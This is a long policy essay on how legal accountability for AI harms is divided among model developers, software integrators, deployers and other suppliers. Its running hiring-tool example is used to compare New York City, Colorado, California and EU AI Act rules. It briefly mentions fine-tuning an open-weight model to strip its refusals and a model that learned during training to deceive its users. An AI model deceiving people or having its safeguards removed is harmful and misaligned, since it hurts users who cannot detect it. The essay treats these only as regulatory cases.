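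If 200 of the 391 employers used tools that the law covered, 18 audits would mean a compliance rate of 9 per cent, but if only 20 did, the rate would be 90 per cent. Of the 26 employers that replied when asked, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Some of them may well have been right, but an outsider can't check without knowing how much weight the hiring managers give to a tool's score.

The study has other limits. Cornell graduates mostly apply for professional jobs, so the results may not hold for warehouse jobs. The students didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants. Still, the search was a fair test of whether the law informs job seekers. Students looking for a notice clicked through an average of 17 pages, and often ran out of time without finding one.

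The published audits look suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work*. Auditors among them said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then refused to post the audit. Wright and colleagues knew of one employer that had taken down an audit with two ratios below 0.8.

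An employer has a financial reason to hide a poor audit result. At the maximum rate for one violation a day, the city's fines come to $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more. An employer with a ratio of 0.67 may reasonably decide that hiding it is cheaper than disclosing it to potential claimants.

### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, reviewed New York City's first two years of enforcing Local Law 144 and, DLA Piper reports, called the enforcement "ineffective". When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, 75 per cent never reached the department responsible. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the helpline advised one caller to complain to the employer that had allegedly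 broken the law.

The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems, including doubts about the auditors' independence and the data they used. The comparison covers only employers that had at least tried to comply by publishing something.

The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it lacked the resources to do much beyond answering complaints. But it was unlikely to have such evidence, because its helpline was losing complaints and an employer's silence could have many explanations. The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has reported.

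Sources disagree about whether the department has the power to look for violations on its own initiative. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives it no power to investigate proactively. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller concluded that the law does allow proactive enforcement and that the department rarely attempts it. If the Comptroller is right, the department could have asked silent employers which tools they use and how much weight they give the results.

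### Which failures come from binding employers

The lost complaints and the superficial reviews are failures of enforcement. A city that regulated vendors instead could make the same mistakes, although it would have fewer companies to check.

Employers' silence is a problem mainly because of what triggers the law. Wright and colleagues propose that the law cover any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. They also suggest that employers publish their audits in one common repository. The city could make both changes while still binding only employers. Employers that used no such tool would still be silent, but the department could check by asking what software they had bought, which is much easier to verify than how managers weigh a score.

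Employers hide bad results because the city made them publish their ratios but set no minimum and gave them no legal protection for publishing. A vendor with a bad audit would be just as tempted to hide it.

The audits are shallow partly because the duty falls on deployers. The auditor can calculate a ratio of 0.67 from the supermarket's records but, without the vendor's data, may be unable to find out why it is so low. Even if the auditor found the cause, the supermarket could only lower the pass mark, rely less on the score or stop using the tool. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City, so a duty on deployers can change what they do, but it can't make anyone repair the product.

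New York's experience is therefore weaker evidence against holding deployers accountable than it looks from the numbers. New York could fix most of what went wrong without shifting accountability away from deployers. But nobody has yet shown that a better version of the law would reduce discrimination, and Wright and colleagues could not tell whether the existing law had reduced or increased it.

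### Colorado drops its assessments

Colorado's original plan was broader. Its 2024 AI Act, SB 24-205, imposed a duty of reasonable care on both developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems (Byte Back, 2026). Deployers would also have had to manage risks systematically and carry out impact assessments. Businesses criticised both of these requirements, according to the law firm Lathrop GPM.

The act never took effect. Colorado postponed it from February to June 2026, while officials including Governor Jared Polis worried about its effects on innovation and competition. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it. CFO Dive reports that xAI objected in particular to the duty to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", which it called unconstitutionally vague. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that on 27 April a federal court temporarily barred the state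 from enforcing the act.

Legislators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, four days later. It passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on 14 May (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). Officials had wanted to revise the 2024 act since its passage, but the lawsuit and the approaching start date probably explain why they finally did it in two weeks.

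The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions from 1 January 2027 and mostly requires companies to share information. It contains no general duty of care and no duty to assess a system's risks. A developer must tell deployers the tool's purpose, the categories of data used to train it, its known limitations and how people should review its results, and must notify them of important updates. In the hiring example, the integrator counts as a developer and would have to warn the supermarket if it knew that the tool was unsuitable for warehouse jobs. The company that trained the underlying model would probably have no duties under the law unless it had designed, marketed or contracted to supply the model for such decisions.

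The supermarket would have to tell applicants that it uses the tool. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, it would have to explain in plain language what part the tool played. The applicant could then correct wrong information about herself and, "to the extent commercially reasonable", have a person reconsider the decision. That person would need training and the authority to overrule the tool, and could not simply defer to the score.

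Colorado's trigger is also wider than New York City's. Colorado's law applies when a tool "materially influences" a decision about work, housing, credit, health care or another listed subject, which means its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. If a score counted for a fifth of the decision and an interview for the rest, New York City's law normally wouldn't apply, but Colorado's probably would.

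PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the change as a shift of focus from the technology to its real-world outcomes. That is true of what triggers the law but misleading about the duties it imposes. The rejected applicant would learn that a tool had scored her, and someone would look at her application again. But reviewing one application can't reveal that the tool passes 30 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women. That takes a comparison of the two groups, which the new law doesn't require anyone to make.

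Enforcement could be as weak as in New York City. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and until 2030 he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. Legislators gave his department $46,190 to implement the act for the first year, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

The detailed rules were still in draft in late October 2026. The attorney general's office had said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjusted. Crenshaw (2026) replied for the US Chamber of Commerce, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, that this promise wouldn't bind future enforcement decisions. The Chamber asked that the rules not apply until at least twelve months after the office publishes the final version.

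### California's narrower trigger

California's rules on automated decision-making, under the state's consumer privacy law, also take effect on 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares them with Colorado's. California covers only businesses that have roughly $28 million or more in annual revenue, handle the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or make more than half their revenue from selling or sharing such information. Colorado has no size limit and includes nonprofits.

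The California rules apply only if a business uses a tool to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as human involvement, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, consider it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A large supermarket chain that left most applications unread would fall under the rules. It could avoid them by having trained staff read every application, which might be the best result for the applicant. But as in New York City, an outsider would find it hard to tell whether the staff had read the applications or just approved the scores.

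A covered business has to explain the tool to people before using it on them. It must also let them opt out or appeal to someone who can overturn the decision. An employer doesn't have to offer an opt-out or an appeal if it uses the tool only to assess whether applicants can do the job, and the tool doesn't unlawfully discriminate. An employer that wants to rely on this exception may have to show that the tool doesn't discriminate, so it has a good reason to calculate its impact ratios.

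### Whether buyers can demand evidence

Critics of this approach say that deployers have too little access, skill and bargaining power to answer for software they didn't build. The Center for American Progress (2023), a think tank, quoted the AI Now Institute's warning that audits "place the primary burden for algorithmic accountability on those with the fewest resources". AI Now was criticising audits in general, but its warning applies especially well to a law like New York City's. A restaurant with 20 employees can't make a software company open its training data to an auditor, and wouldn't know what to look for in the data.

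Defenders can reply that a buyer doesn't have to understand a model to demand evidence about it. The supermarket could refuse to sign a contract unless the vendor supplied test results for warehouse jobs, gave an auditor access to the tool and promised notice of any changes. It could reserve the right to cancel if an impact ratio fell below 0.8. If enough customers made such demands, vendors would have to test their products to stay in business, and the government would never need to regulate them directly.

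There is a little evidence that holding deployers to account also leads vendors to get audited. A month after Local Law 144 took effect, Wright and colleagues had found 14 audits from employers and five from software vendors, which the law didn't bind. The vendors probably commissioned theirs because customers wanted them. But five is a small number, and an audit that the vendor commissions is only weakly independent.

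The reply is weakest where it relies on deployers' bargaining power. A national supermarket chain can negotiate, but a small restaurant has to accept the vendor's standard terms or go without, because a vendor with 700 customers would hardly notice losing one. Those terms might even require the restaurant to cover the vendor's legal costs if the tool discriminates.

Colorado's law addresses part of this problem. Its documentation requirement entitles the restaurant to the same basic information as the supermarket chain, without negotiation. In a discrimination case, the court must divide fault between developer and deployer according to what each did. The law also voids most contract terms that would make one of them pay for the other's discrimination, so Holland & Knight (2026) advised reviewing AI vendor contracts immediately. Other terms remain enforceable, and a large buyer can still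 demand more than the law requires.

The restaurant would still lack what an auditor needs. A developer must describe the categories of its training data but doesn't have to hand over the data, and it can withhold trade secrets if it tells the deployer it has done so. In August 2026 the attorney general's office asked for advice on how to allocate responsibilities when a deployer relies on a tool that an outside vendor operates, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. The office's draft rules would also extend duties to "midstream" developers, Byte Back reports.

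Even a buyer with plenty of bargaining power needs a reason to use it. An employer will pay more for a tool that comes with good evidence if it expects an inspection, but will probably buy the cheaper tool if it expects its city not to follow up on complaints.

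## The case for dividing duties along the chain

The law could bind every organisation in the chain, but for different things. Each would answer for what it knows and controls, and would have to pass on the information that the others need. If the law bound only deployers, a small restaurant would have to produce records it can't get. Developers would have to foresee every use of their models if the law bound only them.

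In the hiring example, the developer would test its model for flaws that could affect many products and tell the integrator what it found. The integrator would test the finished tool and tell the supermarket which jobs the tool suits. The supermarket would use it only for those jobs, watch the results and report problems back. If the tool then rejected a well-qualified woman, an investigator could ask which of the three had failed to do its part. Ignorance would excuse a company only if nobody had been obliged to inform it and it had no duty to find out.

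### Two versions of the principle

The software trade group BSA argues in *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain* that "responsibilities should fit the role of the company", because developers, integrators and deployers each have only part of the relevant information. BSA compares this with privacy law, which separates "controllers", who decide how and why to process personal data, from "processors", who handle it on their instructions.

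The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, published a public-interest version of this case in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023). Brown starts from much the same gaps in knowledge but wants regulators to close them. He recommends that they require ways to pass critical information along the chain, such as datasheets, which record where data came from and how people should use it. He also wants routes for redress both up and down the chain. He warns that the companies closest to the public, perhaps small businesses, may lack the power or access to deal with every risk themselves.

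The two versions differ on what to do about a company's ignorance. BSA treats a company's limited knowledge as a reason to limit its duties, and its paper doesn't propose requiring anyone to expand that knowledge. If the model gives low scores to people with gaps in employment, for example, the integrator can fairly say that it had no insight into the training, and the developer that it didn't know anyone was using the model for hiring. Under Brown's version, the developer would have had to disclose what it knew about the flaw, and the integrator would have had somewhere to send a complaint.

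BSA is right that a duty doesn't protect anyone if it can't be carried out. But software companies control much of the information their customers lack, so they benefit from a rule that excuses people for not having it.

### How the EU divides the duties

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is the fullest attempt to write the principle into law. Most of its duties fall on "providers", meaning whoever places an AI system or model on the market under its own name. In the hiring example, the company that trained the general-purpose model is the provider of the model, the software firm is the provider of the tool, and the supermarket is the deployer. The tool counts as high-risk because the Act's list of high-risk uses covers recruitment, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example.

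| Role under the Act | In the hiring example | Main duties | Apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | The company that trained the model | Document the model, inform firms that build on it, respect copyright law, publish a summary of the training data | 2 August 2025 |
| Provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" | The same company, if its model is among the most capable | Also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | 2 August 2025 |
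| Provider of a high-risk system | The firm that built the tool | Manage risks, check data, test accuracy, keep records, assess conformity before sale, monitor the tool afterwards | 2 December 2027 |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | The supermarket | Follow the instructions, assign competent human oversight, monitor the tool, tell applicants about it | 2 December 2027 |

The duties are meant to work together, with information passing both ways along the chain. According to the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's provider must give information to firms that intend to build the model into their systems. The software firm can use that information in its own risk assessment and then write instructions for the supermarket. If the supermarket finds that the tool is causing harm, it must tell the software firm.

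The EU's AI Act places most of the duties on the software firm, which neither California's SB 53 nor New York City's Local Law 144 covers. That makes sense, because the firm is the only one of the three that handles both the model and the finished product. The Act spreads accountability along the whole chain, but it doesn't require an independent audit of hiring tools. The provider can carry out its own conformity assessment, which is the check that a system meets the legal requirements before it goes on sale.

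### When a duty moves to someone else

Fixed roles would soon become inaccurate because companies rebrand, alter and repurpose the AI systems they buy. Under the current wording of the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

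If the supermarket put its own brand on the hiring tool, it would become the provider, although a contract could allocate the duties differently. It would probably also become the provider if it retrained the tool on its own hiring records in a way the software firm hadn't planned for. It would remain a deployer if it moved the pass mark within the range the instructions allow.

A supermarket that uses an office-hiring tool to fill warehouse jobs is harder to classify. The rule on changes of purpose covers only systems that weren't already high-risk, and this one was. The supermarket would probably still be a deployer, but if the tool's instructions limited it to office jobs, the supermarket would have ignored them.

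The change-of-purpose rule has the most effect where nobody has bought a hiring tool. If a supermarket manager pastes 200 job applications into a general chatbot and asks for the best ten, the supermarket may have turned the chatbot into a high-risk system. It would then have all of a provider's duties, including risk management and technical documentation, for a product it doesn't understand.

The chatbot's original provider then has to help. Under amendments made in 2026, this help includes adequate technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. But the provider is exempt if it has "clearly specified" that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Draft guidance from May 2026 gives chatbot companies a second reason to exclude high-risk uses. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), if a provider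 presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't exclude these uses, the Commission will treat them as part of the system's purpose, which makes it high-risk from the start.

One line in the terms of use could thus free the company that knows most about the chatbot from both burdens. This is fair enough if customers take the line as a real warning, but much less fair if the company expects them to ignore it. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) suggests that an exclusion shouldn't protect a component supplier with a contract for the high-risk system if the supplier's marketing or other circumstances show that it knew of the use and accepted it. That limit is sensible and would also suit chatbots. Schnurr wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, in a series that received support or input from members including Apple,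 Booking.com and Microsoft.

### The one-third rule

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the EU AI Act doesn't address who answers for a general-purpose model after somebody alters it. The European Commission tried to fill this gap in July 2025 with its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, under which only those who make significant modifications take on a model provider's duties. As an indicative test, a modifier becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

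That threshold is very high. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of a model's parameters multiplied by the amount of training data, so a firm that fine-tunes a model without changing its size would have to use about a third as much data as the original developer to reach it. If the developer trained on 15 trillion words, the firm would need about 5 trillion. A million job applications of 500 words each total 500 million words, one ten-thousandth of that.

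If a modifier doesn't know and can't estimate how much compute the original developer used, it uses a third of the Act's general thresholds instead: a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. A modifier that exceeds the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them, but if the model carries systemic risk, the modifier must also assess and reduce that risk.

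The one-third rule changes little for the hiring tool. The software firm does not take on the duties of a model provider, but it is still the provider of a high-risk system. It would have to show that its fine-tuning hadn't made the tool unfair.

The hospital attack is a harder case because fine-tuning an open-weight model to stop it refusing dangerous requests takes a tiny fraction of the original compute, so whoever does it falls far below the threshold. The Commission's reasoning suggests that the original provider should answer for it instead. The Commission justified the threshold partly because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how modifications above it will change a model's systemic risk. This implies that the provider should foresee the effects of small modifications, including the removal of safeguards, but that is an inference from guidelines that are not legally binding.

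When it wrote the guidelines, the Commission accepted that few modifications would meet the criterion and said that its approach might change. The number could grow, since developers now use more compute to train models further after the initial run. But the criterion would still not cover the small, cheap changes that remove safeguards.

### What applies in December 2026

Much of this scheme has yet to take effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules just before most of them were due to apply in August 2026. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain Article 25 and the duties of providers and deployers of high-risk systems. These sections will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from 2 August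 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The dates for the general-purpose model rules did not change. Providers of these models have had duties since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. For now, the company that trained the model may owe the software firm documentation, while neither the software firm nor the supermarket owes the applicant much under the Act, though both must still obey discrimination and data protection law.

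One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timetable, updated in October 2026, Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

The postponement will also have effects after 2027. Mayer Brown reports that a high-risk system already in service before the new dates comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though the position is less clear for public authorities. A vendor that put its hiring tool into use in November 2027 could keep it outside the high-risk rules by avoiding any major redesign, which would discourage the vendor from redesigning the tool even if it were biased and needed it.

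There is little evidence so far about the duties already in force. According to a Commission document described in CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies. Nobody can yet compare the EU's division of duties with New York City's experience of placing duties on employers, because most of the EU's duties on integrators and deployers haven't begun.

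### Nobody sees the whole chain

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) raise an objection that would apply even to a scheme in full force. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, they argue that these chains typically have "no one actor in overall control". Modern software companies rent services from each other over the internet, and each keeps control of its own component. A company may know little about organisations even one or two steps away, a limit Cobbe and colleagues call the "accountability horizon".

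Responsibility is harder to assign than a list of roles suggests, because components that work well separately can fail together. For example, one company's service might read scanned application forms and occasionally miss a handwritten date, which the company regards as a minor error. If a hiring tool then treats the missing date as a gap in employment, the two components together penalise people who filled in their forms by hand, even though each passes its own tests.

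The chain also has far more than three contributors. Brown cites an analysis which found that TensorFlow, a toolkit for building models, depends on 97 software modules. Researchers have shown that a flaw in one common library could crash applications built with TensorFlow. The EU's supplier rule exempts most free and open-source components, so the volunteers who maintain such a library would not need a written agreement with the software firm. The firm would have to find the flaw itself.

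The software firm may also have as little bargaining power over its supplier as a small restaurant has over a hiring vendor. Cobbe and colleagues note that AI services typically use standard contracts, at least for smaller clients, and that the market is consolidating around Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A rule requiring the software firm to obtain information from its supplier works only if the supplier provides it.

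David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers in industry, academia and open-source projects for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (2023). Many didn't think it was their job, or within their power, to address the questions in responsible-AI guidelines. Some work they considered necessary seemed to belong to the person before or after them in the chain. Twenty-seven interviews can't establish how common this attitude is, but dividing duties by role could encourage it by letting each company see which duties it can leave to others.

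### Passing information along

One argument for dividing duties is that nobody needs to see the whole chain if each organisation reliably passes on what its neighbours need. Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and each of its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. The 2026 amendments explicitly added AI models to the supplies covered.

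Schnurr compares two ways of organising the exchange. In a "bilateral" system, the software firm deals directly with every supplier, including its suppliers' suppliers. In a "sequential" system, it deals only with the companies it has contracts with, and each of those gets what it needs from its own suppliers. The wording of Article 25(4) points towards the bilateral system, but Schnurr recommends the sequential one because the firm can't sign an agreement with a company it can't identify.

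This answers much of the objection about limited sight, because each company would only have to know its immediate neighbours. But Article 25(4) doesn't clearly cover the exchanges further up the chain, so these would rest on private contracts, and Schnurr wants official guidance on them. Information can also lose its meaning as it passes along the chain. A developer might warn that its model scores people with career breaks too low, but after two companies' lawyers have edited the warning, the supermarket might read only that "performance may vary between groups".

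Some information is too sensitive to pass on to customers, such as details of security flaws or the sources of a company's data. Schnurr suggests publishing general facts about a component, sharing test results under confidentiality agreements, and showing the most sensitive material only to a regulator or a trusted third party. An auditor could fill that third-party role, examining a developer's bias tests once and reporting the result to hundreds of integrators without revealing the developer's secrets. Companies could probably arrange this by contract already, but Schnurr notes that Article 25(4) gives no separate legal basis for sending information to a regulator instead of the customer.

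He would also limit the duty. A customer could ask only for what it needs to meet a specific legal obligation, and could ask for more where a component has more influence on the system's risks. That would spare suppliers many speculative questions. He also proposes that the duty bind only suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system, which is more generous to them. This prevents absurd results, such as holding a weather service responsible for a hiring tool, but gives suppliers a reason to avoid learning what their customers are building.

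Any such duty needs a penalty for breaching it. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported that parliamentary officials had provisionally agreed to allow penalties for breaches of the cooperation duties. Article 25 itself sets no fine because the Act covers penalties in a separate chapter.

### Contracts and shared liability

Companies can fill some of the gaps by contract. A software firm might require its model supplier to give 60 days' notice of a new version, so that it can retest the hiring tool before switching. The AI Office may publish free, voluntary model contract terms, but a supplier that can insist on its own standard contract has little reason to use them.

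A promise from a direct supplier is weak evidence about a company three steps further up the chain, whether the product is gold or training data. Brown describes a 2021 Brazilian police investigation which found that companies had been taking illegally mined gold from indigenous land. The gold may have ended up in phones, tablets and games consoles, even though the technology industry had supplier codes of conduct and audits.

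Joint and several liability instead spares the victim from having to pursue each company in the chain for its share. Suppose a court awards the rejected applicant €10,000 and finds the software firm 60 per cent at fault and the supermarket 40 per cent. If each pays only its own share and the software firm has gone bankrupt, she gets €4,000. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the full €10,000 from the supermarket, which then has to pursue the software firm for €6,000. A company that might have to pay for its supplier's mistakes has a strong reason to ask about them beforehand, and the engineers whom Widder and Nafus interviewed would find it harder to treat a problem as somebody else's.

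EU data protection law has moved some way in this direction. Cobbe and colleagues explain that the EU's Court of Justice has repeatedly found several organisations to be controllers for parts of the same chain of processing, including some that never had access to the data. In practice the court has had to let roles overlap, although BSA offers the same body of law as a model of clearly separated roles. The court has also limited controllers' responsibility, which typically does not extend to stages before or after those they influence.

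Joint liability could make a small restaurant pay for a flaw it had no means of finding, and could lead suppliers to refuse customers in risky fields. The applicant would also still have difficulty proving the case. Brown refers to the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems suspected of causing damage. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

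### AI agents

Duties are even harder to divide for AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task in several steps using tools such as web search or email. Suppose the supermarket replaces its scoring tool with an agent that reads applications, searches the web for each candidate and emails those it rejects. One company trained the model, a second assembled the agent, a third runs the search engine, and the supermarket gave the agent permission to send emails. The agent rejects a well-qualified applicant because it finds a news story about a shoplifter with the same name.

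The principle still gives reasonable results in this case. The model developer could have measured how often its model confuses people who share a name. The company that assembled the agent could have made it check a second detail, such as a home town, before using anything it found. The supermarket could have had a person approve each rejection. The search company returned an accurate news story and did not know that anyone was hiring.

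The EU's requirement for a written agreement fits less well. Schnurr points out that an agent may connect to a web service only while it is running, so the service's owner may not know that it has become part of a high-risk system. Getting that owner's written agreement would be hard. The exemption for open-source tools probably wouldn't help, because free services are usually not open-source. Schnurr's proposal to bind only suppliers with a direct contract would leave the search company out, which seems right. But the agent's provider would then have to assume that search results may be wrong and design the agent accordingly.

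Some products combine several agents. Schnurr describes a financial adviser with separate agents for data analysis, trading, execution and risk evaluation, which may each run on a different model. Their interaction can produce behaviour that none of them shows alone, so someone has to test the combination, in addition to the model developers' separate tests. The company that sells the product is best placed to do this, but if it sells the product for general use and excludes high-risk purposes, Article 25 could make a supermarket that used it for hiring responsible for the testing instead.

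It would help to decide in advance which tools an agent may use. If the agent can call only five named services, its provider can test it with those five and an auditor can check the list. If the supermarket lets it use anything it finds online, the supermarket has created the uncertainty and should be accountable for more of the consequences. Permissions should also be set in advance, since an agent that can only draft a rejection does less damage than one that can send it.

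Records also become more important. Cobbe and colleagues observed that the structure of a supply chain may be fully apparent only after it has produced a result. An investigator could reconstruct the shoplifter error only if the agent had logged its searches, the pages it used, the model version and the permission under which it sent the email. The Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs, but an agent's logs would also have to cover other companies' services.

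Mayer Brown reports that, under the Commission's July 2026 transparency guidelines, an agent dealing with people must disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting. The applicant would at least know which organisation to ask, though not why the agent rejected her.

### Cloud companies, hosts, data suppliers and users

Cloud companies supply the computing power that developers use to train models and that integrators use to run them. They can see who is paying, how many chips a customer is using and for how long, so they may notice a very large training run, but they usually can't tell from this what the model will be able to do. They can also cut a customer off, but closing the software firm's account would stop its tool for every employer that uses it. Cobbe and colleagues found that providers of AI services typically make few, if any, checks on customers' identities or intentions.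 A duty to check the identity of customers who rent very large amounts of computing power would fit what cloud companies control. Making them judge what each customer's product is for would go well beyond that, and give more power to companies on which much of the industry already depends.

Model hosts vary more in what they can do. A public repository that stores models for download can see who uploaded a file and how often people download it. It can attach a warning or take the file down, but it can't recall copies already downloaded. The Commission treats the developer that uploads a model, not the repository, as the model's provider. A cloud marketplace that runs the model on its own computers can do more, because it can suspend access at any time and may be able to watch for misuse. Schnurr notes that an integrator may have a contract with the marketplace but not with the model's developer.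 In that case, the marketplace is the only company that can pass on the developer's warnings.

Data suppliers know where their data came from, who labelled it and, often, whether the people in it agreed to its use. They don't see what a model learns from it. They can stop supplying data but can't remove its influence from a trained model. Their duty should depend on how the customer uses the data. If an integrator uses records once to fine-tune a hiring tool, an accurate description at the time of sale may be enough. If the tool looks up job titles in a database that changes every night, the supplier should also have to tell the integrator about changes that could affect the results.

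Users see outputs that those further up the chain may never see. A recruiter might notice that the tool rejects everyone with a career break, whereas a rejected applicant sees only one decision. Neither can inspect the model or commission an audit, so requiring them to do so would be pointless. The recruiter can stop relying on the score and report the pattern, if the supermarket gives her the authority and somewhere to send the report. If the fault lies in the model, her report has to go through the supermarket and the software firm before it reaches anyone who can correct it. Brown argues that companies need ways to send such problems back up to the supplier best placed to fix them.

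## The case for regulating large companies as a whole

Some dangers come from how a large AI company operates, rather than from any one model, product or customer. Suppose the developer of the model behind the hiring tool discovers a far cheaper way to train powerful models and stores the details on a badly protected server. A hostile government steals them and builds a powerful model of its own. Documenting every model it sells and warning every integrator about known flaws would not have prevented the theft, because the fault lay in the developer's own security.

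Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, use a theft of this kind to argue that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers as companies. Whether the law applied would depend on a company's size, not on its particular models or their uses, though some rules could still concern those. The company's duties would cover how it trains, tests, guards and uses its models, and how it manages its staff and internal oversight.

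### Risks that belong to the company

A law that covers only the properties of a model would miss failures in how its developer is run. For example, a developer might fail to vet a new employee, who then sabotages the systems that guard against accidents. Or it might quietly abolish the internal body that had the power to stop a dangerous release.

Models can also be more dangerous together than apart. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with two models. One is a highly capable agent that has no secret information about biological weapons, and the other is much weaker but has that information. An evaluator who tested them separately might clear both, yet anyone inside the company who connected them could create a serious risk. Similarly, if a developer used an unreleased model internally to trade on the financial markets, the danger would depend partly on the trading strategy, the staff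 and the other software involved.

Regulating the company also avoids having to define a "new" model. Developers constantly fine-tune and combine existing models, so a law that requires a report on each new one has to specify how much change makes a model new. Illinois lets each developer decide. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency it has found in anything it is training, storing or using. It might also have to disclose major decisions between reports. A developer then couldn't avoid reporting by calling a new model an update.

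One argument for regulating large AI companies as a whole is that they resemble banks more than drug companies. A drug company can't usually make a pill more dangerous after shipping it, so US regulators approve drugs one at a time. A bank can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight through a failure in its own processes, so regulators supervise the bank itself, with requirements that depend on its size. On this view, a model with hundreds of millions of users is closer to the bank's product, because attackers keep finding new ways to manipulate it, so the developer has to keep monitoring it. A proposal in Lawfare, which also borrows from financial regulation, would create a self-regulatory organisation whose rules legally bind every frontier developer, subject to appeal to a government supervisor and then to a federal court.

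The comparison with banks is limited because bank supervisors have agreed measures of a bank's health, such as how much capital it holds against its loans. There is no comparable figure for an AI company. Regulating the whole company ensures that someone examines its security and internal oversight, but without an agreed standard, the auditor would have to use their own judgment about whether these were good enough.

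Ball and Ramakrishnan also think that rules on how AI is used protect poorly against the worst risks. If a model learned during training to deceive people, its users would be the victims, and few of them could detect the deception. Rules on uses also reach far more companies. Under a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025, a business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. That is an extreme reading of the bill, and a court might well have rejected it.

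The proposal would not help the rejected applicant, because Ball and Ramakrishnan exclude software built for a single task and accept that harmful uses may need their own laws. It is an alternative to the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, but not to New York City's hiring law.

### A trigger based on spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan draft an illustrative clause covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced, general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or that plans to spend that much in the current one. Because planned spending counts, a new laboratory that had just raised $3 billion and meant to spend half of it this year would fall under the law before training its first model.

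Some proponents of regulating companies as a whole estimate that five to ten US firms produce frontier systems. They expect a threshold based on a company's spending to need revision less often than one based on a model's properties, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models do. Legislators without a technical background can also understand a company's budget more easily than its training methods.

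A threshold based on research spending needs rules about what counts. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles for rules that would limit gaming without discouraging companies from reducing risks. If safety tests counted towards the total, for example, a developer that had spent $990 million could cross a $1 billion threshold by spending another $20 million on tests, so the rules could easily discourage testing by accident.

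### Size in existing laws

The three state frontier laws pair their $500 million revenue threshold with a compute threshold, so a supermarket chain with billions in sales isn't covered.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on the computing power to train frontier models. The 2026 amendments replaced that spending threshold with the revenue threshold. As a result, a laboratory that had spent $400 million on training and earned $20 million from customers would have been a large developer under the original version but isn't one under the amended Act.

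The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms and search engines, bases its audit requirement on the number of users. The European Commission can designate a service as "very large" once it has an average of 45 million monthly users in the EU. The company that runs the service must then hire an independent auditor at least once a year to check that it complies with the DSA. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox, which brought the total to 28 services, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The three have until January 2027 to comply.

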